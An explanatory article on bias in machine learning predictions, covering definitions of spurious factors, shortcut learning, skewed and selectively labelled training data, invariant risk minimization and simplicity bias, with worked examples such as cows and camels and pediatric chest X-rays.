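# Bias in machine learning predictions: spurious factors, skewed training data and social prejudice

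## What does it mean to say that a model's prediction is biased?

Bias in machine learning is a systematic fault in the predictions of a model, a computer program that derives its rules from data. Banks use such models to judge loan applications, and hospitals use them to read X-rays. Engineers often call a model biased when it relies on a misleading clue from unrepresentative data, as when a program recognises cows by the grass around them. Lawyers and social scientists more often mean that a model reproduces a society's prejudices, which can happen even when the data are accurate. In *Bias in Machine Learning*, a survey of the technical literature, Dignum and Bensch found that authors do not always define the word and that their definitions sometimes contradict one another.

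### How a model learns from examples

The models at issue are mostly supervised, which means that developers train them on cases with known answers. Each training example pairs a description of a case with the right answer, the label. In the loan example that Dignum and Bensch use, the description lists an applicant's income, property, credit history and so on, and the label is 1 for "approve" or 0 for "refuse". Together these examples make up the training data. Training is a search for a function f that turns each description x into a prediction f(x) close to the label y. The most common measure of closeness is the sum of squared errors over all the examples:

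L(f) = Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The training algorithm adjusts the numerical weights inside the model to make this sum, the training error, as small as it can.

A factor is any property of a case that a prediction could depend on. Some factors are columns in a table, like income. Others are not recorded separately in the input. For example, an image model takes a grid of pixel values, but its prediction can depend on the picture's background, the scanner that took it or the patient's age.

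*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) defines correlation broadly, as a tendency for a change in one variable to coincide with a change in another. Training error is calculated only from predictions and labels, so a correlation between a factor and the outcome stays in the model if it lowers the error, whether the factor causes the outcome, results from it or accompanies it through an accident of data collection.

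*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example in which a quantity X₁ causes an outcome Y, and Y causes X₂. One can think of X₁ as the amount of virus a patient took in, Y as the severity of the illness and X₂ as the patient's temperature. Let Y equal X₁ plus random noise with a variance of 10, and let X₂ equal Y plus noise with a variance of 1. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives an average squared error of 10. The best linear prediction from both factors puts a weight of 1/11 on X₁ and 10/11 on X₂, and its error is only about 0.9. Training therefore puts nearly all the weight on temperature, which is a consequence of the illness. This works well until something changes how temperature relates to severity, such as a drug that lowers fever. The prediction from both factors then goes badly wrong, while the error of the prediction from X₁ alone stays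 at 10.

Much of the method's success also comes from making predictions without a model of causes. A spam filter, for example, contains no theory of what makes a message spam. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) describes such predictions as bets on indirect clues, and they are often correct.

A low training error is weak evidence of a good model, because a model can memorise its examples. Developers therefore split their labelled cases at random, train the model on one part, and use the other, the test data, to measure its errors on new cases. This exposes memorisation but not reliance on accidental links, because both parts come from the same collection and contain the same links.

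*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on test images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned positions. A rule based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would have sorted the training images correctly, since the moons were also smaller than the stars. Nothing in those images favoured the rule the researchers intended. The network had learned a shortcut, which is a rule that works on the training data, and on test data from the same source, by relying on a factor it should not rely on.

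### Two definitions of bias

Under one common definition, the spurious-factor definition, a model is biased when its predictions rely on a spurious factor that it learned from skewed training data. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025), a paper on image models, similarly describes bias as excessive reliance on backgrounds, poses or demographic attributes that the training data link to the label. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) treats gender and race, like image textures and backgrounds, as possible spurious features that raise average accuracy and cause errors for particular groups. The definition has four conditions, and a model must meet all of them to count as biased.

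For a factor to bias a prediction, the prediction must depend on it, and a correlation in the training data does not show that it does. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, distinguishes the attributes that correlate with the label in the training data from the subset that the trained model uses. For example, most of the cows in a photo collection may stand on grass, but a model trained on it may still recognise them by shape.

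The factor must also be spurious, meaning that it is correlated with the outcome in the training data but the model should not rely on it. Researchers disagree about whether "should not" means that the factor does not cause the outcome, that the correlation will not last, or that using the factor does harm.

The model must also have learned the dependence from data. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the US health department's Office for Civil Rights, gives the example of a hospital that may discriminate by sorting emergency patients with a flowchart that screens out people with disabilities. If a committee wrote the flowchart without fitting it to data, it doesn't meet the spurious-factor definition, however unjust its results.

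Finally, the training data must be skewed relative to a target population, the cases on which people intend to use the model. Skew is a systematic difference in make-up, and it can come from how people chose or measured the cases. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) expresses the choice of cases as a single number, ρ. When ρ is 0.5, the sampling is fair and the spurious factor has no correlation with the label. When ρ is anything else, the sampling favours one value of the factor, and the training data show a correlation that the true distribution lacks.

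Data are skewed only relative to a particular population. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) counted 4,558 children among 489,743 patients in the public collections that reported enough about age. That is under 1 percent, whereas children accounted for 4 percent of imaging examinations in seven US healthcare systems. This shortage of children makes the collections skewed for a model that hospitals will use on all patients, but it doesn't matter for a model meant only for adults.

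Under the social definition, a model is biased when it encodes the prejudice or injustice of the society that produced its data, even if the data are representative and accurate. *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues, 2020) similarly defines bias as an inclination or prejudice in an AI system's decision for or against a person or group, especially in a way that people consider unfair.

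The word also has two technical uses, separate from both definitions. In statistics, the bias of an estimator is the difference between its average over many repeated samples and the true value. A forecaster who announces a 20 percent chance of rain whenever the chance is 10 percent is biased in roughly this sense. *Algorithmic Bias*, a set of University of Illinois course notes, uses this example to show that people sometimes prefer a biased figure, because it leads more of them to prepare for rain. Inductive bias is a learning method's preference for some functions over others, such as linear regression's preference for straight lines. Dignum and Bensch trace this usage to a 1980 paper by Tom Mitchell. Every learning method needs some such preference, because infinitely many functions fit any set of examples perfectly and most of them are useless on new cases.

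### When is a dependence genuine?

People who suspect a model of bias often ask whether its dependence on a factor is genuine. They could be asking whether the model uses the factor at all, whether the factor's link to the outcome holds in the target population, or whether it is permissible to use the factor for the model's purpose. These questions need separate answers, for example when a diagnostic model uses a patient's age.

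Pfeuffer, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, trained an image model on a popular public collection of chest X-rays, with 1,341 images of healthy patients, 219 of patients with Covid-19 and 1,345 of patients with other viral pneumonia. The first version relied heavily on the letter R that marks the patient's right side on some X-rays. They trained a second version to base its predictions on the body, and it reached an accuracy of 94.5 percent. The team then studied heatmaps, which mark the regions of an image that most influence the output. The physicians among them noticed that the heatmaps marked areas around the shoulders, where the bones of a growing child differ from those of an adult. An inspection of the collection showed that all the healthy and viral pneumonia images came from children, while the Covid-19 images came mainly from adults, so every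 adult in the collection had Covid-19.

A model relies on age if its output changes because age changes, not because something that accompanies age changes. The heatmaps make such reliance likely here, since the shoulder bones reveal a patient's age and have no bearing on pneumonia, but they don't prove it. The children's images came from a separate pediatric collection, so the model could have responded to peculiarities of that collection's equipment or image processing instead, and the team did not test this by changing only the signs of age in an image. Age also can't explain the whole result, because it could not have separated healthy children from children with pneumonia. When the team removed the Covid-19 images and retrained the model on children alone, its accuracy was still 93.9 percent. Pfeuffer and colleagues conclude that the mixture of sources explains the high score at least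 in part, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

Suppose the model did use age. Relying on age would be warranted to the extent that it carried information about Covid-19 in the target population, and it did carry some. Roberts, a researcher who commented on such datasets in DOTmed's *Machine learning models for diagnosing COVID-19 are not yet suitable* (2021), noted that children were far less likely than adults to get the disease. But the collection greatly exaggerated this difference, making adulthood a near-certain sign of Covid-19. A hospital also X-rays adults with healthy lungs or other infections, and a model that equates adulthood with Covid-19 will misdiagnose them.

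Using age is plainly warranted when diagnosing an enlarged heart. Healthy children have larger hearts relative to their chests than adults do, so doctors use a higher threshold for calling a child's heart enlarged. Erdman and colleagues trained models to detect enlarged hearts using four collections of mainly adult X-rays, then tested them on X-rays of healthy children under 11. The younger the children, the more often the models wrongly reported an enlarged heart (a correlation of −0.93 between age and the false-positive rate). All the children came from one hospital in Vietnam, so differences in equipment could partly explain a gap between their overall rate and that of adults elsewhere, but would not readily explain why the rate was higher for younger children within that hospital. The models failed because they did not adjust for age, and they could not have learned to do so if a developer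 had removed every trace of age from the data.

Even if a link is accurate, a hospital may not be allowed to act on it. Age, race, sex and disability are protected characteristics, which means the law restricts treating people differently because of them. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, a US health law, forbids federally funded health programs from discriminating on these grounds. The HHS Office for Civil Rights explains in its letter that the rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use such traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The office views the use of race with more suspicion than the use of age, which it considers more likely to have a clinical, evidence-based purpose and which may not call for extensive countermeasures.

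The letter also suggests testing whether a tool's output varies with its measurement of age. A positive result would show that the tool uses age, but not whether that use is permissible. Adjusting for age in a heart diagnosis spares a healthy child a false alarm. A triage tool could use an equally accurate link between age and survival to refuse older patients a ventilator, which might well count as discrimination. Age is not a spurious factor in the triage tool if "spurious" refers only to links that fail outside the training data, but it may be one if the term also covers harmful uses.

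## What makes a factor spurious?

Statisticians call a correlation between two variables spurious when neither variable causes the other. Such a correlation can arise by chance or because a third variable affects both. Machine learning researchers also use the word, but seldom with this meaning, so two people can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it relies on a spurious factor.

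### Correlation without causation

Bell and Wang illustrate both origins with the moon. In a small sample of days, the air may be dirtier at some phases of the moon than at others. This pattern arises by chance in the sample and disappears with more data. Tides and moonlight also vary together, but this pattern lasts because the phase of the moon governs both. Tides are largest around full moon and new moon, so very bright and very dark nights both indicate a large tide.

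Whether a factor is causal is a separate question from whether it predicts reliably. The correlation between tides and moonlight is spurious in the statistical sense, because changing one would not change the other. Yet a fisherman without a tide table could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness of the night, in any year. Causal factors, on the other hand, can be unreliable. Drought causes poor harvests, but a model that predicts harvests from rainfall will fail in a region where farmers irrigate.

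Causal knowledge still helps people foresee when a correlation will fail. Someone who knows that the moon governs both tides and moonlight will expect predictions based on their correlation to be bad on cloudy nights, because clouds also change the light. On a popular view of causation, one variable causes another if intervening to change the first also changes the second. Developers can rarely intervene in this way because they work with a fixed set of past cases, and Bell and Wang describe inferring causes from such data as exceptionally difficult.

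### What researchers mean by the word

Bell and Wang studied how machine learning papers explain what is wrong with a spurious correlation. They searched the database Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and kept the 713 papers that had at least one citation and a freely available text. They drew 200 of these at random and discarded low-quality preprints and irrelevant papers, such as those on "shortcut connections", a component of neural networks. That left 49 papers, and they added 16 frequently cited ones from the bibliographies.

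The two authors coded these 65 papers independently, compared their readings and agreed on four recurring justifications, which they call pragmatic frames. They then screened the remaining 513 papers with a research assistant and applied these frames to the 222 that passed, bringing the total to 287 papers. The table shows how many papers used each frame and how many used a causal definition. A paper could count more than once.

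| Frame | Correlations that a model should use | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | Those that hold for unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | Those that are relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | Those that do no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | Those that a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| Causal definition | Those that are causal | 12 | 4% |

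The search terms favour papers that already use terms like "spurious" or "shortcut", and may miss work that calls the same problem "bias" or "confounding". The second round is also weak confirmation of the four frames, because the readers already had the list of frames when they started, although they did look for justifications that didn't fit.

A more serious caution is that a paper can be counted under a frame without using that frame to define "spurious". Researchers often leave the term loosely defined and mention a frame as their reason for working on the problem. For example, under harmfulness, Bell and Wang quote a passage from a paper by Nagarajan and colleagues that lists unfair treatment of minority groups among the consequences of superficial predictions. Elsewhere, the same paper describes spurious features as those that correlate with the label only during training. The 80 papers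 in the harmfulness row therefore associate spuriousness with harm, but fewer may define it that way. The scarcity of causal definitions is a firmer finding, because this uncertainty could not turn 12 papers into a majority.

Sometimes a factor is spurious under every frame. A pneumonia detector that relies on metal markers in hospital X-rays uses a factor that is irrelevant, unreliable, possibly dangerous and not one a doctor would use. In other cases, whether a factor counts as spurious depends on choices that the researchers leave unstated.

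Whether a factor is relevant depends on the task, which somebody has to specify. In Waterbirds, a collection of pictures for testing image models, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and its makers assumed that the background was irrelevant. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, builds a formal definition on this idea. In its definition, a task maps input factors to a target, and some of those factors are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Any correlation between the target and one of the other factors is spurious. If a user instead wants to sort birds by habitat, the water in the background becomes relevant and the bird's features become spurious.

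A list of permitted labels can determine what is relevant without anyone openly deciding it. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph of an angler holding up a tench, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The collection has 1,000 labels, including "tench", "sturgeon" and "scuba diver", but neither "angler" nor "person". With those labels, only the fish is relevant, and a model that recognised a tench by the hands around it would be relying on a spurious factor. If the list had a label for angling, the hands would be relevant too.

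On the relevance reading, a factor can be spurious even when the data are not skewed. Waterbirds spend more time near water than other birds, so they would be correlated with watery backgrounds even in a representative sample. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such correlations "world-induced" and contrasts them with "sampling-induced" ones, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures in a collection. A model that learned from representative pictures to rely on water would not meet the spurious-factor definition of bias, which also requires skewed training data.

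Researchers most often justify calling a correlation spurious by saying that it doesn't generalize, but this means little until they name the cases to which it should extend. Some require only that it hold in the test data. Others train a model on photographs and test it on hand-drawn sketches of the same objects. No correlation holds under every conceivable change, so requiring unlimited generality would make all of them spurious. Even a phrase like "natural distribution shift" is vague, as Bell and Wang point out, because the new pictures could come from another city or another continent, and the correlation might hold in one and not the other. Naming a target population removes much of this vagueness. For example, data can show whether grass is a good sign of cows in the photographs that dairy farmers will send to an app.

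Researchers who call a factor spurious because humans don't rely on it need to say which humans they mean. One complaint is that image models rely heavily on texture, such as an animal's fur, whereas people rely more on shape. But psychologists have studied vision mainly in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and Bell and Wang cite evidence that some key findings differ substantially elsewhere. Resemblance to humans may also be undesirable. A hospital may want a model that detects signs its radiologists miss, and a human-like model for judging loan applications could share a loan officer's prejudice against an ethnic group.

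A correlation can also be reliable and still do harm. Members of minority groups are frequent targets of online abuse, so words for these groups correlate with abusive posts. A model that relies on these words will also flag harmless posts that mention the groups, and Bell and Wang cite a finding that existing filters often rate neutral words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, 95 percent of the blond people are women, so models that learn hair colour from it tend to use gender as a clue. Researchers call this correlation spurious because it involves a protected characteristic, though Bell and Wang think it is unlikely to do much harm to how either sex is portrayed.

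The harmfulness frame also raises the question of whether a model should reflect the world as it is. Most nurses are women and most chief executives of large US companies are men, so an image generator that draws them that way reproduces stable facts. Critics can still object that it reinforces stereotypes. More representative data would not resolve this objection, because they object to the pattern itself.

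### Non-predictive factors and unstable factors

A formal definition could make the word "spurious" less dependent on context, but two prominent attempts have problems. In *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider a set of training examples, each with an input x, a label y and an additional attribute a, such as its background. They call the attribute spurious if it is "non-predictive" of the label. They define a spurious correlation as an association between a and y in which the same attribute occurs with more than one label, as when both cows and camels appear on grass.

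Taken literally, this definition contradicts itself, because an attribute that is associated with the label helps to predict it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this when they explain that models learn spurious attributes because, early in training, these give a more immediately predictive signal than the essential features. They probably mean that a spurious attribute fails to predict the label outside the training data, since they also write that spurious features tend to change when real-world data shift. That reading is sensible, but it again raises the question of which outside data matter.

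Requiring an attribute to occur with several labels causes a separate problem. In the images of stars and moons described earlier, every shape at the top right was a star. That position therefore occurred with only one label and would not count as spurious, although relying on it is a textbook shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes a related objection to the word "non-predictive", because a spurious correlation can be perfect, with a coefficient of 1. The strength of a correlation therefore does not determine whether it is spurious.

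Arjovsky and colleagues use stability as their criterion. They call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. To make this testable, they divide the training data into environments, which could be different places, times or measuring conditions. If 80 percent of the cow pictures from one country show green pastures, and 90 percent of those from another country do, then the correlation between cows and green varies, and a model should discard it. Formally, a set of features Φ(X) is stable if any given value h of those features goes with the same average outcome in every pair of environments e and e′:

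E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] = E[Yᵉ′ | Φ(Xᵉ′) = h]

"Invariant Risk Minimization" describes an experiment in which models had to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers switched a quarter of the labels, so a model that used only the digit's shape could reach at most 75 percent accuracy. They also coloured the digits red or green. Colour agreed with the label in 80 percent of one training set, 90 percent of the other and only 10 percent of the test set. Ordinary training reached 87.4 percent accuracy on the training data but only 17.1 percent on the test data. A method that penalises reliance on unstable correlations reached 70.8 percent on the training data and 66.9 percent on the test data.

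Training environments can therefore expose a spurious factor only if its relationship with the label varies between them. If colour had agreed with the label 85 percent of the time in both training sets, the method would have had no evidence that colour was spurious.

Even when a correlation does vary, discarding the factor can make predictions much worse. In the earlier example from the same paper, the amount of virus determines the severity of an illness, and severity determines temperature. The random variation in severity had a variance of 10. Suppose that in a second hospital, this variance and the variance in the amount of virus are both 20. In a model that uses only the amount of virus, the best weight is 1 in both hospitals. In a model that uses both factors, the best weight on temperature rises from 10/11 (about 0.91) to 20/21 (about 0.95). Temperature is therefore unstable, and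 spurious by this criterion. Yet if the two-factor model kept its weights from the first hospital, its average squared error in the second would be about 0.99, compared with 20 for the model that uses virus alone.

Arjovsky and colleagues accept that drawback because they want protection against the worst case, so they judge a model by its highest error across all the environments that "valid interventions" could produce. A valid intervention must not change how the average outcome depends on its direct causes, and it must keep the remaining random variation within a finite range. It can otherwise do almost anything, such as set every temperature reading to a million. Under these conditions, a model is stable across all environments exactly when it uses only the direct causes of the outcome.

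The stability criterion then becomes causal, and stricter than the statistician's. Illness causes fever, so their correlation is not spurious in the statistical sense. But if a model predicts illness from temperature, it relies on an effect of the outcome, which is spurious by the strict criterion. This criterion is hard to apply because, as Bell and Wang point out, people almost never know the causal structure that determines which interventions are valid.

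The strict version, which allows only causes, would oddly make a tumour's own shadow on an X-ray a spurious factor if the X-ray's label came from a biopsy. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that when people label pictures by looking at them, the picture causes the label. With a biopsy label, the shadow is an effect of the tumour and plays no part in causing the label.

Tests on real data are also evidence against a general rule of using only causes. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt compared models on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For diabetes, they classed education, sex, marital status and past smoking as causes, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects. They put obesity and diet in a wider group of arguable causes, because diabetes and its treatment also affect a person's weight and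 habits. In all 16 tasks, models that used every available factor were more accurate than models that used only causes, both in the original population and in a new one. Adding effects of the outcome to the causes improved accuracy in new populations. Special-purpose causal methods, including the one from Arjovsky and colleagues, generally did no better than standard models that used the causes or arguable causes.

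Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the datasets with the largest gaps. Many of the supposed causes, such as race and place of birth in predicting income, were among the factors whose links to the outcome changed most between populations, while the links of many non-causal factors hardly changed. Since a true causal mechanism should stay the same, they suspect that Nastl and Hardt misclassified some factors or that unmeasured variables distorted the links. They also ran a simulation with one cause and several non-causal factors. The model that used only the cause did better when the non-causal links reversed between training and testing, but the model that used all the factors did better when those links stayed the same.

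The two teams disagree less than this exchange suggests. Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory but question whether data of this kind meet its assumptions. Machlanski and colleagues accept that non-causal links can be stable across the populations that matter in practice. Both positions imply that developers should decide whether to keep a non-causal factor based on how much its link to the outcome is likely to change in the target population.

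### Factors that are partly a cause

Age is a difficult case for all these definitions. Ageing contributes to many diseases, so by a causal definition age is not a spurious factor for them. But a dataset can exaggerate its influence, as did the collection of chest X-rays in which every adult had Covid-19. Other factors may also explain part of a correlation with age, such as heavier smoking in an older generation or doctors' greater readiness to test older patients. Nobody can change a patient's age to separate these contributions. Even if a factor is a cause, its link to the outcome may not be stable. When Machlanski and colleagues looked at predictions of public health insurance coverage, age was one of the supposed causes whose links shifted markedly.

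A measure from Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, runs into the same difficulty. Mehta defines the bias of a model with respect to an attribute A as

I(Ŷ; A | Y)

The framework measures bias as the conditional mutual information between the prediction Ŷ and the attribute, given the true label Y. If the model predicts a disease and the attribute is age, the measure is zero when predictions carry no information about age either among people who have the disease or among people who don't. A model that correctly assigns higher risk to older patients will usually flag more of the old than of the young in both groups, so its measured bias will be above zero even if every risk estimate is accurate. Mehta concedes that the framework's results can break down "when spurious features are actually causal".

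Classifying whole factors as spurious or genuine is a problem because a model can give a genuine factor too much weight. Suppose that in the target population each additional year of age multiplies the odds of a disease by 1.05. A model learns a multiplier of 1.08 because its training data came from a clinic whose sick patients were unusually old and whose healthy patients were unusually young. Over 30 years, the model multiplies the odds by about 10 instead of about 4.3. Its reliance on age is partly warranted, and only the excess comes from the skewed data. If the developer removed age, the model would lose the warranted part too, and could rate a 40-year-old and a 70-year-old with the same symptoms as equally at risk. To correct the weight instead, the developer needs to know how the disease varies with age in the target population.

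## How does skewed training data lead a model to rely on a spurious factor?

If a clinic's sick patients are unusually old, its data will exaggerate a real link between age and disease. Other datasets contain a link that doesn't exist in the target population, or reverse one that does. A model trained on such data learns to rely on the link because using it lowers the training error. Neural networks often rely on an easily learned factor more than its accuracy justifies.

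### How a collection creates a correlation

Collecting data unevenly creates a correlation when the collection misses particular combinations of factors. Suppose the target population contains equally many cows and camels, with half of each on grass and half on sand. If photographers find their cows on dairy farms and their camels in deserts, the collection misses cows on sand and camels on grass, so animal and background become correlated. Missing half the camels regardless of their background would not create this correlation.

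The odds ratio measures such a link. Here it is the odds that an animal on grass is a cow, divided by the odds that an animal on sand is a cow, and it equals 1 when there is no link. If r stands for the share of each combination that enters the collection, then

odds ratio in the data = odds ratio in the population × [r(cow, grass) × r(camel, sand)] / [r(cow, sand) × r(camel, grass)]

Halving the rates at which images of camels on grass and camels on sand enter the training data leaves the odds ratio between animal and background unchanged. But if cows on grass and camels on sand are 19 times as likely to enter as cows on sand and camels on grass, the odds ratio rises from 1 to 361.

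A correlation can also arise without anyone preferring certain combinations, if both the factor and the outcome affect which cases enter the data. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, 10 percent have diabetes and 10 percent have gallstones, independently of each other. Then 100 people have both, 900 have only diabetes, 900 have only gallstones and 8,100 have neither. The local hospital sees everyone with either illness, and a tenth of the others (810 people) for unrelated reasons. Among its patients with diabetes, 10 percent have gallstones, just as in the town. Among its patients without diabetes, 900 of 1,710 do, or 53 percent, because the hospital sees everyone with gallstones but only a tenth of the people with neither illness. A model trained on the hospital's records to predict gallstones would treat the absence of diabetes as a warning sign, which works for the hospital's patients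 but not for the town as a whole.

Past decisions also affect which cases enter the training data. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, discuss the problem of selective labels, in which developers can observe an outcome only for people who received a favourable decision. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. A court can learn whether defendants commit new crimes before trial only if a judge releases them.

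Selective labels can reverse a correlation. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have a steady job and half have a guarantor, independently of each other, and the bank lends to anyone with at least one of these. Its records include the job but not the guarantor. Applicants with both would repay 96 percent of the time, those with only a guarantor 92 percent, those with only a job 80 percent and those with neither 50 percent. Among all applicants, 88 percent of those with jobs would repay, compared with 71 percent of those without. Among approved applicants, everyone without a job has a guarantor, so those without jobs repay more often (92 against 88 percent). A model trained on these records would rate applicants with a steady job as less likely to repay.

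The bank may have no outcomes at all for some kinds of applicant. Mitchell and colleagues describe two ways developers fill this gap. They can extend the pattern among approved people to everyone else, although models often perform poorly on cases unlike their training data. Or they can trust the earlier decisions and assume that everyone refused would have failed to repay, which is convenient but unlikely to be true.

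Measurement can skew data even when the sample is representative. Courts often use re-arrest to measure crime. Suppose that 20 percent of released defendants commit a new crime in each of two districts, but the police arrest 60 percent of the offenders in one district and 30 percent in the other. The recorded rates are then 12 and 6 percent, and a model trained on them will wrongly learn that living in the first district doubles the risk. Mitchell and colleagues give a similar example from lending. Credit records often count only loans from formal banks, so they understate how reliably people repay in immigrant communities that have relied more on informal lending.

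Chance also produces spurious correlations, and Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) list this sampling noise among their sources in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. A yes-or-no factor that is present in half of all pictures, regardless of the animal shown, has a 2 in 1,024 chance of perfectly separating five cows from five camels. But photographs contain many factors, and among 5,000 independent ones like this, about ten would separate the animals perfectly. Unlike this noise, skew is systematic, so a larger sample from the same source keeps the false correlation and makes it look better established.

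### Cows, camels and a learner that makes no mistake

Suppose a developer has 1,000 training pictures, 500 of cows and 500 of camels. 475 of the cows stand on grass and 25 on sand, while 475 of the camels stand on sand and 25 on grass. The pictures are blurry, so the animal's apparent shape indicates the correct animal only 90 percent of the time, whatever the background. In the target population, each animal is equally common on both backgrounds.

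The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is right for 95 percent of the 1,000 training pictures, 50 percent of the target population, and none of the rare combinations, which are cows on sand and camels on grass. A rule based on shape is right for 90 percent of all three groups. Training reduces errors only on the training pictures, where the background rule makes 50 errors and the shape rule makes 100, so it favours the background rule.

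A learner could also combine the two factors. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a picture shows a cow are the initial odds, multiplied for each factor by how much more often its observed value occurs with cows than with camels. Take a camel-shaped animal on grass. The initial odds are 1 to 1. Grass appears with 95 percent of the cows and 5 percent of the camels, and a camel-like shape with 10 percent of the cows and 90 percent of the camels:

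(1/1) × (0.95/0.05) × (0.10/0.90) = 19/9

The odds are 19 to 9 that the animal is a cow, a probability of about 68 percent. The table gives the expected numbers for all 1,000 pictures.

| Background and apparent shape | Cows | Camels | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, cow-like | 427.5 | 2.5 | Cow |
| Grass, camel-like | 47.5 | 22.5 | Cow |
| Sand, cow-like | 22.5 | 47.5 | Camel |
| Sand, camel-like | 2.5 | 427.5 | Camel |

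The best guess follows the background in every row, and shape changes only the confidence of that guess. An ideal learner therefore makes the same predictions as the background rule and gets all 50 rare pictures wrong, even though its predictions are the best ones its data support. Given the added information that the target population was balanced, grass would no longer favour either animal, and the odds that the camel-shaped animal is a camel would become 9 to 1.

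When background and shape conflict, the model follows the background because it agrees with the label more often in the training pictures. If the background had matched the label in only 85 percent of those pictures, its odds would have been about 5.7 to 1, lower than the 9 to 1 for shape, and the model would have followed shape in every conflict. A modest change in how the developer collects pictures can thus reverse a model's predictions on all the conflicting cases.

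Suppose that 95 percent of the target population also consists of cows on grass and camels on sand. The training data are then no longer skewed, so relying on the background is not bias under the spurious-factor definition. Switching to shape would raise the error rate from 5 to 10 percent. But the model still misclassifies every camel on grass, which may matter a great deal to someone whose camels live on grass.

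If the background matched the animal in 92 percent of the target population, it would still be a better guide than shape, but the odds that a camel-shaped animal on grass is a cow would be 11.5 to 9 instead of the 19 to 9 the model learned. The model would still make the more likely guess, but with 68 percent confidence when 56 percent would be correct.

### Why networks favour easy factors

Trained networks often use the background to identify an animal, even when its shape alone would identify it without error. Researchers call this simplicity bias, because networks tend to rely on simple patterns although more complex ones may predict the label equally well or better. A patch of green is a simpler pattern than the outline of a camel seen from any angle.

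*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) derives a condition under which a network learns the spurious factor faster than the core factor, which always agrees with the label. In the paper's setup, the label and the spurious factor each take the value +1 or −1, and they agree in a share α of the training examples. The network scores each example by adding a core part and a spurious part, each with its own weights, and the sign of the score is its prediction.

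Training proceeds by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. At the start the network is undecided, so on average every example pulls equally hard towards its own label. For the core part, all these pulls agree. It grows at a rate of β_c/2, where β_c is the strength of the core factor, or how readily the network responds to it. For the spurious part, a share α of the examples pull towards "grass means cow", and the remaining 1 − α pull against it. The net pull is α − (1 − α), or 2α − 1, so this part grows at a rate of β_s(2α − 1)/2. It grows faster than the core part when

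β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

If 95 percent of the pictures match, 2α − 1 is 0.9, and the network at first gets worse on the rare combinations if the background is more than about 1.11 times as strong as the shape. Suppose it is twice as strong, with β_s = 2 and β_c = 1. The spurious part then grows at a rate of 0.9 and the core part at 0.5. For a cow on grass the two add up, and the score moves towards "cow" at a rate of 1.4. For a cow on sand they conflict, and the score moves towards "camel" at a rate of 0.4, although the shape is a perfect guide. If only 60 percent of the pictures matched, the background would have to be more than five times as strong as the shape for the network to get worse on the rare combinations at first.

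Fazla and Hashemi checked the condition by training a simple linear model on artificial data with various strengths and values of α. The errors on the rare examples changed where the condition predicted they would. They also trained a standard image network on Waterbirds and tracked its scores for landbirds on land during training. Scores for the background alone settled much sooner than scores for the bird alone.

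The proof covers only the start of training, and it assumes an extremely wide network that processes the two factors separately. Fazla and Hashemi also leave the strengths unknown. The condition therefore explains why skew and ease of learning can make up for each other, but a developer could not use it to predict what a particular network will do.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) examines whether the network recovers later. Each example is a list of d entries, each either +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, a relation called exclusive or (XOR). Neither entry alone carries any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. The third entry is the spurious factor, which equals the label in all but a small share λ of the examples. The remaining entries are noise.

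LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a two-layer network learns the third entry first, and exponentially fast. The network also begins to learn the XOR relation, but from a much smaller start. Once it classifies the common examples confidently, they produce almost no error, and the training signal for learning anything more fades. As d increases, accuracy approaches 100 percent on the common examples and 0 on the rare ones. This happens even with enough data for the network to have learned XOR if the third entry had been pure noise.

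The proof requires the share of rare examples to shrink towards zero as d grows. If the share stays constant, the evidence is more encouraging, though it comes from simulations and a simplified calculation for a single neuron. In that calculation, the spurious part stops growing when its confidence matches the true odds, which are 19 to 1 if 5 percent of the examples are exceptions. The remaining errors on the exceptions then drive the learning of XOR. By LaBonte and Muthukumar's formula, XOR grows about three times as fast with 5 percent exceptions as with 1 percent. In their simulations with enough exceptions, the network eventually learned XOR and classified both kinds of example correctly. Some neurons specialised in XOR, but the network also retained the shortcut, as other neurons kept responding to the third entry.

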